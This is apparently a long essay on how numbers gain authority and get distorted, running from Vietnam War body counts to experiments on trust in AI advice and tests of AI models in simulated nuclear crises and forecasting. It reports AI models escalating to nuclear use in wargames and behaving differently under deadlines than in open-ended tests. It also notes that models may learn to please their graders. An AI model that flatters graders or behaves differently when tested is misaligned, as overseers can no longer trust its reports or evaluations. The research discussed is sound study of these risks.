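| | At the start | After five years without success |
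|---|---|---|
| Chance of victory in the next year | 5% | 6.7% |
| Chance of ever winning | 50% | 33% |

After five years, a general could truthfully report that the chance of victory in the coming year was higher than ever, while an adviser could truthfully warn that the chance of ever winning the war was now much lower. The even chance at the start is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. In a real war, someone would have to estimate that figure by judging the enemy, the subject McNamara neglected, according to Basha i Novosejt. Of the generals who answered Kinnard's survey, 56 percent agreed that planners had not sufficiently considered the enemy's will and determination.

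## Theory: why numbers carry authority and how targets distort them

Most of the generals who answered Kinnard's survey thought planners had neglected the enemy's will, and most thought commanders had often inflated their body counts. The neglect of will relates to the authority of numbers, since leaders may give more weight to things someone has counted. Inflated body counts are an example of distortion, because people who gain from a number may falsify it or change how they work to improve it.

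Undue trust in numbers and distortion by targets can occur separately. When the computer that scored hamlets rounded a score down, planners bombed that hamlet more often, although nobody had cheated. When callers told Schwarzkopf over the radio to make up a body count, the figure he gave was false whether or not anyone believed it.

### Numbers in place of trust

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials turn to numbers and fixed rules largely when outsiders do not trust their personal judgment. His *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996) gives the example of the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways. Early in the twentieth century, people usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority alone, according to *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a chapter of *Trust in Numbers*.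 A 1936 law then required the Corps to show that the benefits of any flood-control project would exceed its costs, just as Congress was greatly expanding such projects.

Electric utilities and railroads did not want to compete with public dams and canals, so they sent representatives to congressional hearings to question the Corps's sampling methods, freight forecasts and interest rates. They seldom won, but after that the engineers had to explain how they had calculated a project's benefits rather than simply vouch for it.

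The Corps' fight with the Bureau of Reclamation did more damage. Both agencies wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the choice was to depend on whether the dam would do more for flood control or for irrigation. The agencies measured this differently and got contradictory answers. Congress backed the Corps, President Franklin Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight went on for more than a decade. The government eventually pushed all its agencies toward uniform methods.

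Porter therefore sees strict calculation partly as a sign of weakness. In the interview *The Greatest Number* (Florin and Porter), he says experts often disliked the rules they followed and would have made adjustments and exceptions if skeptical outsiders had let them. The rules did not remove politics. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that the Corps had to look impartial while respecting the customs of Congress.

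Much of this fits the Pentagon. McNamara's young civilian analysts could not appeal to combat experience, and generals such as Thomas White openly doubted their judgment, so the analysts needed arguments that people who distrusted them could check. McNamara also had to choose between services that, much like the Corps and the Bureau, each had an interest in the answer.

Larsen's thesis on performance measurement in war, *Substitute for Victory*, argues that political leaders used metrics to show progress to the media and the public, while military commands used them partly to keep politicians from interfering. In 1967, MACV's audiences included the media and the public as well as politicians.

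Porter's theory is less useful for explaining McNamara's own taste for statistics. McNamara had relied on them since the Second World War, including as a senior executive at Ford, and he used them in private with Kennedy, who trusted him. Porter doesn't attribute every use of numbers to distrust. He writes that accountants would count money anyway, but that distrust explains why they had to stick so closely to standard figures and keep their opinions out of the accounts. Similarly, distrust probably explains the pressure for one official total of enemy strength better than it explains why anyone was counting.

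The Kings River dispute also shows that having a number does not automatically win an argument. *Funny Numbers* (Porter, 2012) proposes half-seriously that every favorable comparison is unfavorable to somebody else, who will challenge it. A figure has the most authority when its audience distrusts personal judgment and has no rival figure of similar standing. In 1967 the CIA had a rival to MACV's estimate of enemy strength, but eventually gave it up.

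The claim that numbers carry authority would be in doubt if people gave a judgment the same weight in words as in numbers, even when they distrusted the person offering it. The cases of Gouré and Sarris cannot settle this because officials welcomed Gouré's message but not Sarris's. A proper test would present the same message to similar people, in words to some and in numbers to others.

### The McNamara fallacy

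Daniel Yankelovich, a public opinion researcher, named the McNamara fallacy in a 1971 speech to a marketing conference. He described four steps:

1. Measure whatever is easy to measure. He thought this was fine as far as it went.
2. Disregard what is hard to measure, or give it an arbitrary number.
3. Presume that what is hard to measure is not very important.
4. Say that it does not exist.

Yankelovich warned marketing executives against carrying a useful method too far, and praised its strengths in the same speech. His steps describe how someone might go wrong, but not why a person who has taken the first step would take the next. Porter supplies one possible reason. An official who has to defend a decision to people who distrust him will find it hard to justify a consideration without a number, so he may leave it out of the memorandum and eventually stop thinking about it.

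McNamara is a doubtful example of the later steps. His memoir and his notes from 1963 show that he acknowledged some things he could not count, and the story that he erased Lansdale's "X factor" is unreliable. Enthoven declined to put a probability on Soviet reactions to missile defense, so he did not take even the second step.

The steps of the fallacy fit the routine reports better than they fit Johnson's decision to escalate in 1965. By that logic, measured considerations should have outweighed unmeasured ones, but his reasons seem to have been largely political, and nobody had measured those. In the routine reports, a monthly form had a space for weapons captured but none for a village's fear of the police, and the officer reading it in Saigon might never learn what was missing.

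### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Distortion requires someone who gains from a number and can change it. Donald Campbell, a psychologist who helped found the field of program evaluation, wrote in 1976 that the more a social indicator is used to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor.

Corrupting the figure and distorting the work are separate harms, and one of Campbell's examples involves both. *Campbell's Law* recounts that if a city judges its police by the proportion of crimes they solve, officers may not record a complaint until they have solved it. If the police solve 30 of 100 reported burglaries, they can raise their rate from 30 to 60 percent by not recording 50 of the unsolved ones. They may also offer plea bargains to suspects who confess to crimes they did not commit, which distorts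 police work because the real burglar is still free. Campbell also used Vietnam as an example, but he admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal.

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, had made a similar remark about monetary policy at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had begun setting targets for the money supply because it had seemed to move predictably with the rest of the economy. In *Goodhart's Law* (2018), a reposted passage, he recalls that some weakening of these relationships was understandable after the oil shock and inflation of 1973 and 1974. But he was struck that the worst breakdowns seemed to affect the measures officials had chosen as targets. In what he calls a "humorous, throwaway line", he proposed that any statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it to control something.

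Goodhart's law can apply even when the original relationship was real and everyone reports honestly. In *What is Goodhart's Law?*, Steele (1999) explains that a real relationship can depend heavily on the institutions that existed when the data were collected. Suppose that districts where troops capture many rifles really are becoming safer, because the rifles come from defeated guerrilla units. If headquarters then starts promoting officers for captured rifles, some will pay villagers to hand in old ones. The rifle count will still be accurate, but it will no longer be a good measure of safety.

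### An officer with two jobs

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, try to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well. They begin with the dispute over paying teachers for their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to neglect whatever the tests leave out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. In the model, a reward increases effort and also determines how people divide it among their tasks.

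A small version of the model, with invented numbers, shows how this could work in a war. An officer spends *k* hours a week on killing enemy soldiers, which headquarters counts, and *s* hours on protecting villages, which it doesn't. The officer cares about both and values each hour at 30 points. Headquarters adds a reward of *r* points for every hour spent on kills. Work becomes more tiring as the hours add up, and time on one task makes the other more tiring too. The officer chooses *k* and *s* to make this total as large as possible:

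(30 + *r*)*k* + 30*s* − (*k*² + *s*² + *ks*)/2

The officer adds hours to each task until the burden of another hour equals its benefit. For kills, this happens when *k* + *s*/2 = 30 + *r*. For security, it happens when *s* + *k*/2 = 30, so each extra hour spent on kills takes half an hour from security.

| Reward for each hour on kills | Hours on kills | Hours on security | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
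| 0 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 15 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 30 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

With the highest reward, the officer works 50 percent more and puts three times as much effort into kills, but nobody protects the villages. The officer's count is honest and accurate, so having an auditor check every body would not fix the problem.

The paper's main model predicts a stronger distortion. It assumes that an hour of work is equally tiring on either task, so any reward for the measured task, however small, draws all effort away from the other. If the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract pays a fixed wage. This result assumes that people will willingly do some work without a bonus, which seems reasonable for many officers, who had reasons to fight other than promotion.

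Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the jobs, so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and gets strong rewards, while another does the rest for steadier pay. In Vietnam this would have meant assigning village security to someone other than the commanders whose careers depended on kills. But a battalion that shells a village to raise its body count undoes the work of whoever is protecting that village, so the army could not have separated the two jobs completely.

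The effect reverses if one task makes the other easier. In the example, suppose an hour spent on kills makes security work less tiring, so the sign in front of *ks* changes. To keep both tasks starting at 20 hours, we also lower the officer's own motivation from 30 points to 10. A reward of 30 points for kills then raises the hours on kills to 60 and the hours on security to 40. Westmoreland's strategy rested on a similar assumption, that destroying enemy units would make the villages easier to protect.

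The multitask explanation would therefore be wrong about Vietnam if security had improved most where commanders had the strongest incentives to kill. Dell and Querubin's comparison of the Marines and the Army suggests the opposite, since villages did better under the Marines, who relied less on firepower. But nobody has measured how strongly each service rewarded kills.

### Choosing a metric for its incentives

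InformIT's *The Intended Uses of Performance Measurement in Organizations* distinguishes measurement meant to motivate people ("motivational") from measurement meant to inform decisions ("informational"). The body count served both purposes, because commanders used it to judge their officers and Washington used it to judge the war.

*Performance measurement in military operations* (Blanken and Lepore, 2015) models a leader who has to choose among imperfect metrics and may be uncertain about what kind of officer is in charge and about conditions in the field. It shows that this uncertainty can make the leader choose a metric that causes pathological behavior. Johnson and McNamara faced both kinds of uncertainty. They had no front line to watch, and a report of 250 enemy dead looked the same whether it came from a careful commander or an ambitious one.

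A simpler calculation than theirs, again with invented figures, shows when commanders' incentives should decide which measure to use. Suppose that in 80 percent of months, body counts from honest commanders correctly show whether a district is improving. Counts from commanders who are chasing promotion are right only half the time. Interviews with villagers by an outside team are right in 70 percent of months, whoever is in command. If more than a third of commanders are chasing promotion, the interviews are the better measure, even though an honest count is more accurate. The threshold is lower if those commanders also neglect the villages or kill civilians to raise the count.

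A leader should therefore judge a metric mainly by the incentives of the people who report it when they can change it and would gain by doing so. Otherwise, its accuracy matters more. The captured enemy records that the Systems Analysis Office used were a scattered and possibly unrepresentative sample, but the medics who kept them did not depend on American commanders for promotion.

Hoecherl's *The Evil Genie* offers a quick test of a metric. If you can imagine a good outcome with a bad score, or a bad outcome with a good one, the metric needs more work. The body count fails both parts of this test. Troops will report no enemy dead in a district that the enemy has abandoned, and they may report hundreds in one where they have killed many civilians.

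Hoecherl, a US Air Force major, gives a recent example from his own service. One of its readiness ratings divides the number of available people by the number of authorized positions. A unit with 90 people for 100 positions scores 90 percent, and cutting ten positions raises the score to 100 percent without adding anyone. He once saw a highly educated group, assigned to improve readiness at certain units, recommend that those units get no new authorized positions so that their ratings could recover. He also warns that organizations promote the people who do best on the existing metrics, and that these people are the least likely to question the metrics once in charge. A wartime army that promoted officers for high body counts could have the same problem for years after the war.

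### How authority creates distortion

The two mechanisms often occur together because a number that people trust is worth manipulating. In *Funny Numbers*, Porter describes how nineteenth-century asylums published cure rates to persuade donors and legislators to support them. Some American asylums claimed to cure 90 percent of new patients. In 1877 Pliny Earle, an asylum superintendent in Massachusetts, reexamined the figures and found that the asylum at Worcester had excluded patients who died there from its calculation, and that very few institutions corrected for relapses. One of Earle's own former patients had entered an asylum 59 times in 29 years and left as "recovered" 46 times.

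Porter cautions against blaming numbers for this kind of dishonesty, since institutions often adopted them to try to control it. General Krulak's optimistic 1963 report relied on conversations, and MACV's officers would still have had reasons to report progress if they had written essays instead of tables. An AI model's reports could have the same problem, since the model may learn in training to please whoever grades it, even though it has no career to protect.

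If rewards cause the distortion, errors should usually favor the person reporting. MACV's low estimates of enemy strength fit this pattern because they made the command look successful. MACV also undercounted South Vietnamese dead, but this undercount made an ally look bad and probably came from a poor definition. The hamlet ratings are the best evidence against the theory. Advisers had reasons to show improvement, yet Pool and colleagues found no evidence that they inflated their ratings. That check was not fully independent, however.

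## Experiments on people given numbers or AI advice

In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested whether an estimate carries more authority when it is stated as a number. They gave 407 national security officials at two American military colleges the same estimates, either in words or in figures. Most of the officials were US officers at about the rank of colonel, and a quarter were civilians from the intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies. The experiment tested the fear that figures create "illusions of rigor", which is close to the claim that the Vietnam metrics gave a false sense of rigor.

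### The same odds in words and in figures

In one scenario, the Islamic State group is holding three American aid workers in Syria, and special forces have rehearsed a rescue. Some participants read that the hostages were "likely" to be at a certain compound and that, if so, soldiers were "very likely" to bring them out alive. Others read 65 percent and 80 percent instead. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how strongly they supported the raid and waiting for more information. Other scenarios involved a drone strike and aid to foreign security forces, and each came in pessimistic, neutral and optimistic versions.

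| Participants | What they read | Change in support for acting when figures replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| 208 officials, National War College | All three scenarios | −0.10 points (not statistically significant) |
| 199 officials, Air University | The neutral hostage scenario only | −0.81 points |
| 1,458 members of the public | All three scenarios | −0.45 points |

Support for acting fell or barely moved when people were given figures, though it should have risen if figures gave the estimates false authority. The Air University officials also became more inclined to wait for more information, by almost a full point. Their shifts in support for acting and in preference for waiting were both about half a standard deviation. Figures did not make good odds look better and bad odds look worse. These results run against the warning from Vietnam, at least in its simplest form.

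The effect at Air University was unusually large because officials there saw only the scenario where figures mattered most. The War College officials also lowered their support in that scenario, by 0.92 points, but hardly changed it in other scenarios.

The words and the figures may also have meant different things to readers. Friedman and colleagues used "unlikely" and 35 percent as equivalent descriptions of the risk that the raid would hurt civilians. According to an earlier review that they cite, people usually take "unlikely" to mean about 16 percent. Participants who read the words also saw a scale that put "unlikely" just below "even chance", which probably narrowed the gap but may not have closed it. Some of the caution among participants given figures may therefore have come from seeing a higher risk, not from seeing a number. That would still favor using figures, since a president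 who would refuse a 35 percent risk of harming civilians ought to know that "unlikely" means 35 percent.

Every version also told readers that the analysts' judgments were subjective and based on incomplete information. An estimate without that warning might seem more reliable to a leader, but the experiment did not test this.

### Figures and the people who write them

Figures did more harm when officials had to produce them. The War College officials and another 1,561 members of the public estimated the chances that 35 statements were true, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some answered in percentages and others chose from seven phrases. Friedman and colleagues graded the answers with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), so a lower score is better. Someone who gives a 90 percent chance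 to events that happen 70 percent of the time scores 0.25 on average, while someone who gives them a 70 percent chance scores 0.21.

The officials who used percentages scored 14 percent worse than those who used phrases, and among the public the gap was 11 percent. Other ways of converting phrases into numbers put the officials' gap at 6 or 8 percent. Percentages led people to give more extreme answers. The officials' answers were on average 26 points away from 50 percent when they used percentages, and 19 points away when they used phrases. The weakest estimators accounted for most of the gap in scores, and among the better half of participants, scores did not differ significantly between the two formats.

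Training may fix much of this. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved how they judged uncertainty. If an AI system writes the figures in a crisis assessment, whether they are too extreme depends on the model. But human analysts who adjust those figures or add their own could still make the assessment worse.

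### Following a machine's mistake

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgment. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for it among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Participants read either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that testing was still under way. In both cases, the researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

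Participants with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice. Their estimated chance of switching was 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for those with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. Participants did not consistently favor AI advice over human advice. They switched most often for a well-tested human analyst, but they preferred an untested algorithm to an untested human. Hiding more of the aircraft made rounds harder and raised switching by 3.5 percentage points after AI advice and by 4.1 after human advice.

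Changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake. Participants got an average of 2.65 of five practice rounds right, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is close to guessing has a good reason to follow an adviser that has supposedly passed extensive tests.

For *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 of the earlier participants who were 25 or younger and had some university education. The main analysis covers AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

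| When the AI was wrong | Estimated share who followed it | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| West Point cadets | 8.3% | 4.4–12.1% |
| Young, university-educated public | 18.2% | 15.0–21.3% |

The cadets' military training may explain the difference, but the two groups also differed in other ways that could explain it. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The cadets also got 77 percent of practice answers right, compared with 52 percent for the public. The estimates adjust for practice scores and for knowledge of AI, but such adjustments are rarely perfect.

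Cadets switched about as often for the AI (6.5 percent of rounds) as for the human (6.1 percent). The description of the adviser had a larger effect. They switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-placed trust. But chance decided whether the advice was right, so a "tested" adviser was no more accurate than an untested one, and the cadets could not have known that. A president told that an AI system has passed extensive testing would be in a similar position, unless someone produces the test results.

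### Rejecting good advice

The opposite error is algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice even when it is good. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 percent of trials and the public in 45 percent, far more often than either group followed bad advice. They caution that people may have been confident in their own answers rather than distrustful of the AI.

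The figure probably has a more basic problem, because it seems to include rounds where the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right. Keeping the correct answer in those rounds would have counted as rejecting good advice. The paper describes the analysis as covering disagreements between participant and AI, but the analysis has 516 rounds. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, there would be only about 524 easy rounds with AI advice, whether or not the AI disagreed.

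There is better evidence of aversion among soldiers judging whether to strike. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a detailed replica of an AI system for choosing military targets. Its abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike threatened heavy collateral damage. Explanations of the AI's recommendations led participants to evaluate them more thoughtfully and reduced the aversion, which is an improvement only when the recommendations should be followed.

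Senior American officers also appear to be selective about which AI systems they trust. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey in which officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges rated their trust in imaginary AI systems used in a large war. The descriptions randomly varied nine features, including precision, human control and civilian casualties. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.59 for systems with moderate precision and 0.70 for those with the highest. Trust was slightly higher, by 0.07, for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and officers preferred systems that kept some human control.

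These officers rated descriptions and never received any advice, so their ratings cannot show what they would do with it. In a crisis, an officer might follow a system's advice more or less often than their stated trust in it would suggest.

Both errors have contributed to deaths in real operations. Horowitz and Kahn recount that in 2003, failures in the tracking and identification systems of the Patriot air-defense missile helped cause two accidents that killed three people. An established practice of relying on the automated settings made matters worse. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

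### Long and confident answers

A language model can give reasons along with its advice, and readers may take fluent reasons as evidence that the advice is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 301 people in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

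The researchers also measured each model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer, which participants never saw. A useful measure of confidence should be higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen incorrect one. The table shows how often this happened with the models' ordinary explanations. Guessing would score 50 percent.

| Model | Internal confidence | Readers' confidence |
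|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 59% |

The explanations evidently left out much of the available information about which answers were doubtful. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

Steyvers and colleagues then changed the wording and length of the explanations. Readers were much more confident in an answer that began "I am sure" than in one that began "I am not sure". Longer explanations also made them more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one 34. A paragraph of reasons at the end of the president's one-page AI assessment could therefore make the 30 percent estimate more persuasive without making it more accurate.

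The experiment used old models and deliberately included questions on which those models were often unsure. Newer models would get more of these questions right. But the effect of length comes from how people read, and there is no obvious reason a better model would remove it.

Rejecting the model's answers did not help these readers either. On the multiple-choice questions, which they also answered themselves, they chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 percent of the time, whereas the model was right on 39 percent of those questions. Few of them knew the subjects well. A diplomat who has dealt with the adversary for twenty years might do better, though research Lushenko reviews found that people and AI together often perform worse than the better of the two alone.

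### What might reduce over-reliance

The simplest remedy is to make the wording match the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect by reanalyzing only the responses where the two already matched. For those responses, readers' confidence more closely matched whether an answer was correct, but their own answers were no more accurate, because they could recognize a doubtful answer without knowing a better one.

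Recognizing doubt is of little use in a quiz that requires an answer, but a leader often has other choices, such as asking for more intelligence or taking a step that is easy to reverse. The Air University officials became more willing to wait when they saw the odds as numbers, so showing uncertainty might improve a leader's timing even if it does not improve the leader's guess about the adversary.

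A good track record can make people less likely to catch a system's errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Presumably they stopped checking. To take invented figures, suppose readers catch half the errors of a system that is right 80 percent of the time, but only a tenth of the errors of one that is right 98 percent of the time. In 100 assessments, the weaker system leaves ten errors uncaught and the stronger one about two. The stronger system is still much safer overall, though each of its errors is more likely to go unnoticed. That advantage would disappear if its rare failures came mostly in crises, where the situation is unfamiliar and a mistake does the most harm.

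According to another review cited in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), the most effective designs get people to engage critically with the advice and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. Kahn and colleagues also recommend training, better design and better procedures, after examining accidents with Tesla cars, airliners and air defenses. Advice about an aircraft's wings is easier to verify than advice about a foreign leader's intentions. A practical substitute for verification would be to have a person write an independent estimate before anyone sees the AI's. Leaders could also ask a second AI model, but Steyvers's participants saw only one model's answer to each question, so the study did not test whether a dissenting model would have made them more careful.

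### From a survey to a president

Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of the general public partly by arguing that fairly junior personnel, not "elites working in the White House", identify aircraft. This is reasonable for their purpose, but it makes their results weak evidence about a president. Of the experiments here, the one in which colonels read a rescue plan comes closest to a president's task, but its participants had no staff to question and nobody's life depended on their answer.

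The aircraft experiments may understate reliance on AI, because participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. A president might read the AI's estimate first and form a view around it. The participants also had no careers at stake. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute, *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know*, points out that a commander who trusts personal judgment and is wrong may look negligent, while one who followed the AI can claim to have used the most advanced tool available. The advisers who prepare a president's briefing could feel the same pressure to follow the AI.

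Other differences would reduce the AI's influence. Lushenko cites research by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo showing that leaders "give inferential weight to information in proportion to its vividness". A phone call with the rival leader is much more vivid than a percentage. If soldiers become warier of AI as the risk to civilians grows, a president considering war might be warier still.

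None of these experiments put participants under time pressure like that of a crisis. Participants who had ten seconds to identify an aircraft started fresh in the next round. A president with two hours to decide may be tired, may hear conflicting reports throughout, and cannot undo a strike. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people tend to read figures and explanations than of how strongly a president would react to them.

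The experiments also leave out ranking, a common use of numbers. Friedman and colleagues' officials considered one proposed action at a time, and the figures made them stop and think about its risks. The planners who bombed Vietnamese hamlets used grades to help choose among thousands of places, and the rounding of scores affected their choices. The president's imaginary page is closer to the planners' situation in one respect, because it puts an 8 percent chance of war for a private warning beside 14 percent for an alert. A reader could easily choose the lower figure without asking whether the AI can tell 8 percent from 14.

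## Tests of AI models as crisis analysts and forecasters

Too few real crises have occurred for anyone to check odds like those on the president's imaginary page directly, so researchers have put AI models through simulated crises and scored their forecasts of ordinary events. They have also tested whether models guess, change their answers or tailor them to please the grader.

### Simulated nuclear crises

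In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Schneider and colleagues had five language models run invented nations. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in rare cases to the use of nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

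In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move and announced an intention. Both sides then acted simultaneously, and their actions could differ from what they had announced. The available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

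| Level reached, as a share of each model's games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alerts and signals | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack or above | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Payne reports that 95 percent of the games involved tactical nuclear use. This figure may be too high, because it seems to count every action at or above that level on the scale. The higher actions include threats and a "final nuclear warning", so the figure may include games in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon.

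The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. The models never chose any of the eight concessions on the list, which Payne finds "somewhat alarming". But a side that conceded while its opponent pressed on would have automatically lost territory.

Another rule gave nuclear-level actions a 5 to 15 percent chance of going further than the player intended. Two of the three all-out wars began this way, when accidents escalated GPT-5.2's choice of the final warning in one game and a limited nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini chose all-out war once, and Claude never did.

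The most important result for a president with two hours to decide is that GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline than in open-ended ones. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, mostly because it held back, but won six of eight games with a deadline. Someone who had tested it only in open-ended games would have thought it was cautious. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, such as a threat to the regime's survival, so the time limit may not be the only cause.

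These models were playing leaders who had to win, but an adviser has to say what is likely to happen. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the adviser's job by asking eight American and Chinese models to recommend a course of action in 76 crises written by international relations experts. The choices were to do nothing, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons. Depending on the model, 8 to 23 percent of recommendations were to threaten or use nuclear weapons, but every model recommended actual use less than 2 percent of the time.

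That is far below the rates in Payne's games. Part of the difference is that a game offers many chances to escalate. A 2 percent chance on each turn adds up to about 28 percent over 16 turns, roughly the average length of Payne's games. The rest could come from the different models, playing against an opponent, or being told to win. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran their own wargame, in which AI players controlled two nuclear powers with a border dispute, and the answer they give in the title is "We Don't Know."

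A small change to the prompt can change the result. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) partly repeated the 2024 game with a small model, Mistral-7B. Adding an instruction of fewer than 50 words, which told the model to write down its thoughts about de-escalation before acting, cut its average escalation score by 57 percent. Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But if a sentence or two can halve the escalation, whoever writes the prompt has a great deal of influence over the advice. The score also did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored very well.

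A wargame can show that a model behaves differently under a deadline, or that its advice depends on a detail that should not matter. It cannot show whether a threat would have prevented a war or started one, because a game has no real outcome. *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, a position paper by Matlin (2026), argues on similar grounds that wargames are useful for exposing a model's failures but cannot establish that the model is safe to rely on.

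### Forecasting against professionals

Forecasting contests are scored against real outcomes. The forecasting site Metaculus runs a regular tournament for AI bots, which typically gather news about a question and have a language model estimate the odds. Ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions, and the bots cannot see their forecasts.

Metaculus rewards forecasters for giving a high probability to what happens. To score the bots against the professionals on a yes-or-no question, it divides the bots' probability for the actual outcome by the professionals', takes the natural logarithm, and multiplies by 100. For example, when the bots give an event an 80 percent chance and the professionals give it 60 percent, the bots score about 29 if the event happens and about −69 if it doesn't.

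| What happens | Bots' probability for it | Professionals' probability for it | Bots' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event occurs | 80% | 60% | +29 |
| The event does not occur | 20% | 40% | −69 |

The bots lose more if they are wrong than they gain if they are right, so exaggerating does not help them. If the true chance is 70 percent, both sides are off by ten percentage points and can expect to do almost equally well.

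Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores of a team of leading bots since the series began.

| Season | Bots' average score per question | Did the professionals clearly win? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
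| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

If every question had been yes-or-no, a score of −20 would mean that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about a 49 percent chance when the professionals gave it 60 percent. A score of −0.3 would mean that the bots gave it 59.8 percent. The ten best bots are now statistically tied with ten of the best human forecasters.

Other contests also suggest that AI models are catching up with the best human forecasters. In October 2025, superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, still led the best model on the benchmark ForecastBench, with a Brier score of 0.081 against the model's 0.101 (lower is better), according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. By July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, had published its conclusion in a post titled *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Robert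 de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that the best models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He reversed that view in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

The choice of bot still matters, because a government that bought an ordinary forecasting system might not get one of the ten best. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, and people took the top four individual places.

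### Ordinary questions and rare crises

The questions in the spring tournament came from 17 categories, including geopolitics and nuclear risks. Some had little to do with crises, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter or whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by a certain date. The bots did well without a separate system for each category, which suggests a fairly general skill at weighing evidence and choosing sensible odds. Some of that skill should carry over to a crisis.

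Other parts of forecasting skill may not carry over to a crisis. Metaculus tells its bots that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo" because the world usually changes slowly. This is good advice for a set of 297 questions that are mostly not about sudden breaks with the past, but in a crisis the leader is asking whether the status quo is about to end.

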